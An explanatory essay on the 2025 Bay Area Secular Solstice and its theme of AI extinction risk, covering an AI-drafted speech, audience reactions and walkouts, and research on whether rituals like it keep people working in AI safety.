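The diagnosis is more impressive than the writing. It identified a real gap between the second act's despair and the third act's resolve, which the programme still hadn't entirely filled three months later. Sarah and the friendship are invented, which is an awkward flaw in a speech for this holiday. Arnold started Solstice because he wanted words that people could sincerely mean, and human speakers at the ceremony usually describe people they have known and lost. An audience that knew who had written the speech wouldn't have been deceived, but it would have heard an imitation of a personal story.

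Arnold did plan to tell them. He wanted to present the song and speech as a sample of how well AI models could help people make meaning at that point. He thought they didn't do it very well, but that the results were dramatically better than the piece Claude wrote for Scott Alexander's ceremony in 2022. He felt that Solstice should start to acknowledge that AIs take part in human life, along with the danger from them. But he cut the whole segment because the ceremony was already very long and the subject would have needed more time later in the evening.

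### What people thought of it

The first reactions Arnold heard were good. They came from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anthropic, but also from guests who rarely think about AI and from some who are far more optimistic than he is. He pointed out that unhappy guests probably hadn't contacted him yet.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped with the New York ceremony in 2012, wrote one of the fullest public responses, *Little Echo* (2025), two days after the event. He shares Arnold's belief that humanity probably won't make it, though he thinks it could easily go either way. In the middle of the ceremony he nevertheless heard in his head the phrase "I believe that we will win", from an advertisement for the United States men's football team at the 2014 World Cup, which he noted the team did not win.

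Mowshowitz was crying as he wrote. He planned to spend the rest of the day with friends, fly home to his family, and then go back to following and explaining AI news almost every day. He urged readers to set aside three hours for the recording and sing along, especially if they disliked the culture behind it.

Amanda Luce, whose blog post RNS quotes, worried beforehand that a ceremony about AI would exclude newcomers and people with ordinary concerns. But she felt seen as she walked through Berkeley to the afterparty. She wrote that the service "was for the AI Doomers", and that it is sometimes important for people to hold the rituals they need for themselves.

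Mowshowitz's and Luce's responses show that the ceremony worked for the people Arnold mainly had in mind, but they don't show much about the other three-quarters of the audience. Luce's praise even confirms her original worry, since a service for the doomers is to some extent not for everyone else. The person from the dress rehearsal is better evidence that a sceptic could enjoy it, but that is one person, who had helped improve the speeches. A viewer at home, commenting under *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice*, had wanted to attend for several years and found it beautiful.

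The most detailed criticism came from an attendee who had left the 2024 ceremony feeling defiant. The attendee had read Arnold's warning and braced for a dark evening, but the middle hour was still painful and brought up grief and anger they had thought were over. The hopeful part felt more intellectual than emotional, and seemed weakly argued after what had come before. The attendee called the experience "depression as a service" and went home angry and sad.

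The same person was glad the ceremony had happened and admired its artistic coherence, but thought it was for other people. This criticism is stronger than it would be from someone who disliked the whole idea. Arnold had promised himself a brighter light to balance the darkness, but this guest didn't find it bright enough. Guests had made much the same complaint about the first Solstice in 2011.

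### Those who left early

Some people walked out halfway through because they found the ceremony too gloomy or despairing. At least one left after only ten minutes. No count exists, and Arnold mostly heard about them from others. He feared they had concluded that Solstice was about despair, because they missed the later parts that were supposed to help.

He had told people to step out or stop paying attention during the darkness if they needed to. He thought his biggest mistake was not also warning them at that point that the next part might be intense, and telling them that he had worked hard to make sure they would leave better than they came. He could have made that promise honestly because it was about the guests' evening, not humanity's survival.

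The omission mattered because people who are free to leave are most likely to do so when the evening is at its darkest, and they then miss the consolation that comes later. Guests who had only read *Berkeley Solstice Weekend*, the page that advertised the tickets, knew to expect "dark, difficult truths" but not a speech about the probable end of humanity. A clearer warning there might have kept some of them away, which would have been better than having them leave partway through.

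Arnold apologised to anyone the ceremony had hurt and wrote that he had known he was doing something dangerous. He offered to talk with them, or do them another favour if talking wouldn't help, and promised a refund to anyone who left worse than they came. A refund of about $35 doesn't make up for a bad week, but it puts the responsibility on the organiser and gives unhappy guests a reason to get in touch.

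The help Arnold had planned for the same night mostly failed. He had announced a quiet conversation around a firepit at the afterparty in Lighthaven. When he arrived, the firepits were full, and it was too loud for him to direct anyone to the room he found instead. Several guests looked for the conversation and gave up. Some people at the party hadn't been to the ceremony or didn't know about it, and a vocal few had come to make fun of it. Arnold apologised for this too. He thought he should have put up more and bigger signs, and that future organisers might reserve the afterparty mainly for people who had attended the ceremony.

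### What the feedback form found

Arnold sent out a feedback form and particularly asked for replies from people who had felt alienated or disengaged, or who had chosen not to come. He told RNS by email that a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while plenty of others found the evening moving and some found it "healing".

He gave no figures, and LessWrong's index of posts about Solstice had no report of the results by August 2026. mingyuan published her ratings for each piece in 2019, so readers can see which parts of her ceremony worked. Without similar numbers for 2025, "a small minority" is hard to interpret. Five per cent of a full house would be about 25 people. People who left early may also have been less willing than others to fill in a form, although Arnold asked them to.

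The summary is probably right that most respondents were satisfied. Arnold had reason to want good news, but he also asked for complaints more openly than most organisers do and published some of them.

### Is it bad to make a holiday about being sad?

One of these complaints came from someone who had decided not to attend. They thought that rationalist culture is fixated on pessimism and that its biggest holiday shouldn't encourage it. In their view, speakers gain status by being sad and vulnerable in front of everyone, and the ceremony can turn into a contest to make the audience cry.

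Arnold took this seriously. In *Follow through on Bay Solstice*, he argues that rationalists are about as pessimistic as the evidence warrants, and that this makes them quick to notice when something bad is coming. But he thinks something may still be wrong with the culture, and gives Covid as an example. He believes rationalists were right to lock down early, but that a year later their pessimism had become a habit, and many of them were stuck in group households with rules that were probably too cautious.

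The example supports the critic more than Arnold seems to notice, because the way people dwell on a forecast can make them timid or miserable even if the forecast is correct. The charge about status is harder to assess. Audiences do admire a speaker who is openly moved, and Arnold's own voice broke on stage, but this doesn't mean that anyone was performing grief for applause. People who speak at funerals also earn respect for it. The programme did contain one strong dissent from public sadness, which the critic might have liked. Yudkowsky advised people to stop making the end of the world a story about their feelings.

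### Only once

Arnold never intended to do this every year, and wrote that repeating it would be a bad mistake. He did it once because he expected that many people had grief they hadn't dealt with and could use help. He also thought it would violate Solstice's principles if nobody ever either faced the question or openly declined to. After the ceremony he told RNS that AI pessimism shouldn't become the main point of the holiday, because "I don't think it'd actually be healthy."

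The second reason needs only one ceremony. The first may need more, because new people join the community every year and bring new grief, and those who grieved in 2025 still live with the same danger. But the experience of the attendee who went home angry and sad is a good reason for a rest, and a smolstice would suit people who want to return to the subject.

Arnold can't stop other cities from trying it. In Copenhagen that winter, an organiser held a ceremony for twelve people around a table and deliberately left out "The Last Lifeboat". The central candle stayed lit throughout, which made the evening less sombre. According to *Retrospective on Copenhagen Secular Solstice 2025* (2025), the organiser thought this was right for the group at the time, then announced that the next ceremony would be darker and more focused on the end of the world. A host who knows nearly all the guests can judge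 how dark a ceremony should be far better than someone facing a theatre. The Copenhagen host told guests they could pass when asked to state a belief that mattered to them, and two did.

Berkeley's plans for December 2026 are unclear. Arnold's feedback form included a section for anyone who wanted to run a future Bay Area ceremony, in summer or winter, and *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* later announced one for June. Screwtape's list already includes winter ceremonies in New York and Boston, so winter Solstices should continue after 2025.

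## Does the ceremony keep people working on AI safety?

AI safety work is easy to give up because many of the people who do it expect to fail, and they may wait years to learn whether a project helped. A ceremony in which hundreds of people face poor odds together might help them carry on. Arnold had something like this in mind early on. After the 2012 ceremony, he told a guest that a main point of Solstice was that the world may end, and that whether it does may depend on what people do.

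Solstice keeps people working on AI safety only if some of them would otherwise have quit or done less. It could renew their sense of purpose, get them to commit publicly, give them friends in the field, ease their grief, or reward them with status. The evidence for each is different, and none of it is strong.

### Renewed purpose

The clearest account of renewed purpose comes from the attendee whom the 2025 ceremony left angry and sad. In a comment under *Follow through on Bay Solstice*, this attendee remembered leaving Ozy Brennan's 2024 ceremony, which was about ordinary life, "spurred to do my part". The 2024 ceremony did more for their resolve than the 2025 one, even though it was less about AI and the 2025 one addressed extinction directly. The attendee doesn't say what their part was or whether they did it.

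In the speech *Solstice Then And Now*, Maia Werbos remembers a similar feeling from early 2012. Werbos, then eighteen, was singing "Brighter Than Today" with other rationalists and felt part of "an unstoppable movement toward a better world". They were at a weekend meetup where Arnold was trying out songs, not at a Solstice. Werbos has stayed with the holiday, but the speech describes loyalty to a community and its ideals and doesn't mention a job.

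Another guest wrote that the 2012 ceremony had made the danger of a terrible future feel real. Arnold replied that this put the guest on "a short list" of people who said Solstice had helped them realise something emotionally, which was one of its purposes. The list may have been short partly because he had held only two ceremonies by then and most guests never write to the organiser, but he would probably have heard about the effect more often if it had been common. His own change of heart in 2011 came from weeks of preparation, which suggests that organisers may get more resolve from a Solstice than guests do.

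Public accounts of Solstice changing someone's career are hard to find. This is weak evidence against a large effect, since rationalists write freely about why they took or left a job. It is even weaker evidence against the claim that Solstice helps people stay, because people rarely write about staying in a job.

### "I am here"

At the 2018 New York ceremony, where Speyer presided, organisers asked about 100 people in a midtown Manhattan theatre to commit themselves aloud. According to Religion News Service's *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice*, the audience first turned east, south, west and north, promising to honour the virtues associated with each direction. Later they stood, called out "I am here" and promised to join the others in making the world better for future generations.

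A public promise can influence people because they would be embarrassed to break it in front of friends, but this one is almost impossible to break, since most decent lives make the world a little better. It also didn't mention AI. The reporter thought the evening invited people to commit to scientific research on social problems, including death, even if only by giving money. That is more specific, but a guest could agree to it without doing anything in particular.

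Saying the words also requires no sacrifice, and researchers who study commitment look closely at what people give up or risk. *We Never Stop Singing*, an article about Czech pastors during the Covid pandemic, describes two theories of why this matters. Richard Sosis argues that people who spend time or money on a ritual signal that they will cooperate with the group. Joseph Henrich argues that acts involving sacrifice or risk also make a belief more credible to onlookers. The pastors, for example, drank from the same goblet during an epidemic. At Solstice, the most convincing acts of this kind happen outside the ceremony. Learning that the person in the next seat left a secure job to work on AI safety gives a guest better evidence of commitment than hearing a hundred people call out three words.

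Organisers could ask for something more specific. At a summit for people who wanted to reduce existential risk, one speaker gave a talk about facing the danger, then gave everyone ten minutes to set goals for the event. People can check later whether they met a goal. But looking back in 2022, the speaker thought the talk might have been too moralising and emotionally pushy. A Solstice organiser who asked 500 people in the dark to name what they would do about AI would face the same problem, with a much more mixed audience.

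### The weekend around the ceremony

Friends may do more than promises to keep someone in a difficult field. In New York and Berkeley, people can spend a whole weekend together at a gathering held around the ceremony, called a megameetup.

Screwtape (2024), in *On The Rationalist Megameetup*, traces New York's megameetup to several months before the first Solstice ceremony in 2011. People from nearby cities shared cars, slept on New Yorkers' couches and taught one another skills. By 2014 the meetup took place on the same weekend as Solstice, mostly in a group house called Highgarden. The house wasn't available in 2016, so people met in a shopping mall, which they found much less satisfying. Taymon Beal rented an apartment for the weekend in 2017. Screwtape took over in 2019 and moved the meetup to a hotel in 2023 after people complained about the crowding. Skyler (2024), announcing the next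 meetup, reported that the event had filled every space since 2019 and that the new hotel had room for the ceremony too.

Screwtape first went to Solstice soon after college, with hardly any money. Screwtape stayed in a hostel far from the events, ate canned fruit and granola bars, and made no friends. The next time, the meetup had overnight space that was cheaper than the hostel. Screwtape slept there, made lots of friends, and eventually ended up running the whole thing. This is a small natural experiment, because the same person went to a ceremony both times and made friends only after staying overnight at the meetup. (It is also easier to make friends on a second visit than on a first.)

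Another New York guest gave the ceremony more credit, telling Religion News Service that before the 2017 Solstice "we were a group of strangers. Afterwards, we were a community." But Beal's apartment was full of rationalists that weekend, so the guest may have been describing the effect of that gathering as well as the ceremony.

People can make friends with rationalists without staying in AI safety. Screwtape wants newcomers to meet people, visitors from different cities to exchange ideas, and everyone to practise reasoning. People are welcome to look for jobs there, but Screwtape doesn't plan the weekend around that. The Berkeley gathering has closer ties to the field. In 2025 visitors could buy a $50 ticket to the meetup at Lighthaven, and *Solstice Season 2025* invited them to rent rooms and work there for the rest of December. A researcher who works alone in another country could find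 collaborators during that month, and might keep working on AI safety because of them. In that case the ceremony would help mainly by giving everyone a reason to travel at the same time.

### Grief and status

Arnold hoped in 2025 that people who grieved in advance would be less ruled by vague fear. This could help them keep working on AI safety, since it is hard to think clearly about a problem that terrifies you. It could also lead some to quit, because someone who has done the work mostly out of dread may find they would rather teach once the dread lifts. The main speaker at the 2023 Berkeley ceremony told people that they were allowed to work on something else. If a guest did so and was happier, the ceremony would have done them good even though the field lost a worker, so counting who stayed can't measure how much good Solstice does.

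Status is a less comfortable reason to stay. In *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, Arnold divides life among Berkeley's rationalists into the Village, a home among like-minded people, and the Mission, the effort to make sure that human values flourish, which includes preventing extinction. He writes that it's natural to assume a single ladder of status, with a newcomer who has no friends or skills at the bottom and people who regularly deal with billionaires and make decisions about the future of the world at the top. Someone who would feel secure in an ordinary town feels like a failure in this community.

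Solstice brings people from every rung of that ladder into one theatre, and usually some of the speakers are from near the top. This could easily make AI safety work more attractive. But Arnold thought the single ladder was a problem, because people who are always trying to climb have little time for real friendship. He wanted the Village to have its own ladder, so that people could earn respect by looking after the community.

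### What the guest list can show

The list that RNS obtained in 2025 included many AI researchers, so Solstice does reach people in the field. But RNS doesn't say how many there were, and an employer's name isn't enough to tell whether someone works on safety. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, employ people to make AI systems more capable as well as people to make them safe.

Guests also disagree about which jobs help. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears about the companies building superintelligence might think a researcher does more for safety by leaving one of them than by staying.

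Committed people are more likely to attend Solstice, so even an exact count of AI safety researchers wouldn't show whether the ceremony keeps them in the field. Suppose the field has 100 committed workers, of whom 95 per cent stay each year, and 100 less committed workers, of whom 65 per cent stay. Sixty of the first group and 20 of the second attend Solstice, which has no effect on anyone. A year later, 70 of the 80 guests are still in the field, or about 88 per cent, compared with 90 of the 120 who didn't attend, or 75 per cent. The ceremony appears to have kept ten people in the field, but the difference comes entirely from who attended.

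Work can also lead people to the ceremony. Colleagues invite one another, and someone who moves to Berkeley for a job in AI safety lives near the biggest Solstice in the world. Arnold's own account supports this direction. He writes that the Village grew up around people who had come to work on AI risk, and still gets much of its energy from them. He had seen several groups of atheists try to build a community without any such purpose, and fail because they offered nothing special. (Sunday Assembly is a partial counterexample, since it grew to 49 congregations on three continents.)

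One commenter on Arnold's essay described a bleaker possibility, in which the community is mainly a pastime for people in and around the tech industry, and social pressure pulls its most serious members towards the average. If so, many AI safety researchers would attend the ceremony, and it would make them slightly worse at their jobs.

A guest list can be a misleading guide to whether the ceremony keeps people working on AI safety. Heninger worked at an AI safety office, so he would have counted as a committed person in the 2023 audience, but he went out of curiosity. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, he describes an instinctive feeling that he could be there that night but shouldn't "make a habit of coming back". His reasons for doing the work evidently came from something other than the ceremony. The list is also probably missing people who burned out and left the field the previous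 spring.

### A church service without God

No one has published a study of how Solstice affects its guests' careers, but psychologists have studied a similar gathering, Sunday Assembly, which co-sponsored New York's 2014 Solstice. It holds regular meetings modelled on evangelical services, with pop songs instead of hymns and a talk of general interest instead of a sermon. *United on Sunday* (Charles, van Mulukom and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 people recruited at four Assemblies in England with 50 people from four churches.

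Everyone filled in a questionnaire before and after the service. Five questions asked how close they felt to the group and how much they liked and trusted it, on a scale from one to seven. The sixth asked them to show how much they identified with the others by choosing between pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. At the Assemblies, the average score rose from 4.27 to 4.96, a little over half a standard deviation, which is a respectable effect for one morning. Positive emotions rose from 26 to 32 out of 50, and the people whose mood improved most also tended to feel closer to the group.

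Churchgoers felt closer to their congregations than Assembly members did, both before and after. Both groups felt closer afterwards, and the difference between the two increases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Charles and colleagues concluded that the bonding effects were comparable. A more cautious reading is that the study was too small to show whether one group gained more.

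This makes it likely that many people leave Solstice feeling closer to the rest of the audience. It doesn't show that the ritual caused this, because the study had no comparison group that spent the morning at, for example, a concert or a picnic. The participants were volunteers who answered the same questions twice in one day, and they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The most important limitation for the claim about AI safety is that nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond that day, let alone until the next winter.

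There is some reason to doubt that any effect of the ceremony would last a year. Reviewing earlier research, Charles and colleagues note that the health benefits of religious services seem to hold up best in people who attend at least once a month. Sunday Assembly meets that often, but Solstice is held once a year. Regular dinners and meetups may fill the gap for rationalists who live in Berkeley, but guests who fly home to towns with no rationalist group don't have them.

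### Singing in time

The audience sings more at Solstice than at most secular events. In *The ice-breaker effect* (2015), Eiluned Pearce, Jacques Launay and Robin Dunbar tested whether singing bonds strangers. They followed new adult education classes in singing, crafts and creative writing for seven months. After one month, the singers were growing much closer during each class than the other students were. By the seventh month, the other classes had caught up.

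So singing may be a fast way to form bonds that people would form anyway if they kept meeting. That would be useful at an annual event that lasts only one evening, but people who work on AI safety and already see their colleagues every week would gain little from it.

Moving in time with other people may help too. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 60 experiments, Miriam Rennung and Anja Göritz found that synchrony had a medium-sized effect on how warmly and helpfully people behaved towards each other. But the size of the effect depended partly on the experimenters, a possible sign of bias. In *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (2022), Atwood, Schachner and Mehr pointed out that most of the published studies had not properly guarded against experimenters influencing the results, and that several replications with better controls had failed. They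 also asked people who hadn't moved in synchrony to predict its effects, and the predictions matched the published findings, so some of the effect may be a placebo effect.

A placebo effect might be enough for a Solstice organiser, who only wants people to feel close, but it is less useful for predicting whether anyone will still be in the same AI safety job a year later.

### Painful rites and strict rules

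Peter Turchin, who studies the history of complex societies, explains the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse's theory of ritual in a blog post about his university's graduation ceremony. Rare and painful rituals, such as initiations, create very strong ties within small groups. Soldiers who suffer through boot camp together, for example, will risk their lives for one another. Frequent and mild rituals, such as weekly worship, create weaker ties, but they can connect people who have never met, in groups as large as a religion of a billion people.

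A public Solstice doesn't fit either description well. It is as rare as some initiations, but sitting in the dark for a few minutes is not an ordeal. In Mauritius, people drag heavy objects for hours with hooks through their skin. According to *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science*, participation in such rites is associated with larger anonymous gifts to charity and a broader sense of who belongs to one's group. Even if the pain causes the generosity, no Solstice organiser could or should imitate these rites. On Whitehouse's theory, a sombre smolstice among close friends is more likely to create lasting ties than a ceremony for 500 people in a theatre.

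The theory rests partly on comparisons between whole societies, in which small societies tend to have the rare, painful rites. These comparisons don't measure a ritual's effect on a particular person. Some initiations kill people, so one of Turchin's readers also asked why anyone would put up with painful rituals if pleasant ones bind people too.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the demands that 83 nineteenth-century American communes made on their members, such as giving up alcohol or handing over possessions. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but stricter rules made no clear difference in secular communes.

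This is awkward for anyone who hopes to strengthen Solstice by making it more demanding. Arnold writes in his essay on the Village that every village needs some standard, "some kind of costly signaling", to help its members work together. If the communes are a guide, a secular community may get less from such demands than a religious one. But the comparison is loose, because commune members commit their whole lives, while people who attend Solstice give an evening and about $35. The strict communes may also have attracted more devoted people from the start, the same difficulty as with the guest list.

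All of this research concerns ties to a group. A person can love the rationalist community and still leave AI safety, or stay in the field for years without liking rationalists. The evidence supports a modest argument that the ceremony makes people feel closer, some of them become friends, and having friends in the field makes it easier to stay. Fewer people are affected at each step, and nobody has measured the last one.

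### How Solstice could drive people away

The most obvious danger is despair. High odds of disaster don't make AI safety work pointless, because lowering them from 90 to 89 per cent saves as many lives as lowering them from 10 to 9. But people need more than a calculation to motivate them, and someone who comes home convinced that humanity is finished may find it harder to care about their work. Arnold is mild evidence against this worry, since he carried on working after his p(doom) passed 50 per cent, a change he mentions in *Future Proofing Solstice*.

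Solstice may also put off people who could help the field. In one of the speeches that nobody gave in 2025, the speaker would have complained that when rationalists imagine not working on existential risk, they think only of founding a start-up or earning money to give away. A nurse or a schoolteacher in the audience hears little about lives like theirs in such a conversation. They probably wouldn't have become AI researchers, but they vote and have friends who might have become interested. On the other hand, people can disagree with the host and still feel at home. Tchetchetkine told RNS that she was "not as doomy as Ray", and she has helped produce the Berkeley ceremony since 2015.

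Pressure to agree is a subtler problem because it can look like success. In his essay on the ceremony, Heninger argues that people mostly believe what is normal among the people around them, and that Solstice speakers have unusual power to decide what is normal for rationalists. He guessed that the median p(doom) in the 2023 audience was about 25 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers and 0.5 per cent among forecasters. The gap doesn't show who is right, and it may have existed before the ceremony. But people who work on AI safety because everyone they know is frightened have a weak reason to continue, and they may do poor research if they are afraid to question the group's assumptions.

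It can also hurt them. Someone who ran workshops for rationalists later recalled people who felt they had to keep working at one of the community's organisations or their lives wouldn't matter. Arnold seems to have understood this danger, because he writes that people need to be able to spend years exploring the Mission, decide it isn't for them, and not feel the years were wasted. He also thinks the Mission sometimes requires telling people their project is doing harm and should stop. A ceremony that made everyone more determined to continue would make that harder.

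Finally, the hopeful half of the evening could lead people to build powerful AI instead of working on safety. Heninger was struck by hearing songs about a glorious future run by powerful AI on the same night as warnings that AI could kill everyone. He thinks this hope is a major reason some people try to build such systems. As an example, he cites a tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. The tweet was about Yudkowsky's influence in general, not Solstice. But a young programmer who leaves the theatre longing for that future could reasonably apply to a company trying to build it.

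### A study the organisers could run

Berkeley's theatre fills up, so the organisers could run a fair test by holding a ticket lottery. They could set aside 100 tickets and invite 200 people to enter. Because chance would decide who attended, devoted and wavering workers should be spread about evenly between the two groups. Those who lost could have a guaranteed seat the following year, after completing the last questionnaire. The researchers would have to ask them whether they had watched the livestream or held a smolstice in the meantime.

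Everyone would fill in a first form in November, before the draw. They would report their job, their weekly hours on AI safety, how likely they think they are to be working on it in a year, their p(doom), and whether they feel hopeless. They should also report how many friends they have in the field. Wache gives a good question from a retreat's feedback form, on which participants estimated how many additional people working on AI safety they would now feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour. The average answer was 6.7.

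The second form should go out about two weeks after the ceremony, when its immediate emotional effect has had time to fade, and the third the next November. The third would repeat the same questions and ask anyone who had left the field why they left and whether they were glad. A rise in p(doom) among the guests, without a similar rise among the losers, would be evidence that the ceremony was shaping beliefs, which Arnold says it shouldn't do. The researchers should make a special effort to reach people who walked out early. They should also publish their plan beforehand, including which results would count against the claim.

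A study in New York could also test whether friendships explain most of the benefit, because people there can buy a ticket to the ceremony, the meetup or both. If they do, people who went only to the meetup should do about as well as those who went to both. People would choose their own group, so the comparison would be weaker than a lottery, but the first form would show how much the groups differed at the start.

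Sample size is the main difficulty. With 100 people in each group, researchers could probably detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations on measures such as motivation or weekly hours, which is smaller than the immediate rise in closeness at the Assemblies. Whether people stay in the field is harder to study. If 85 per cent of those who lost the lottery were still working on AI safety a year later and Solstice raised this to 90 per cent, researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the theatre holds, so organisers would have to combine several winters or several cities. A single year's lottery could still rule out a very large effect, and it would require little more than sending three questionnaires and turning some applicants away.
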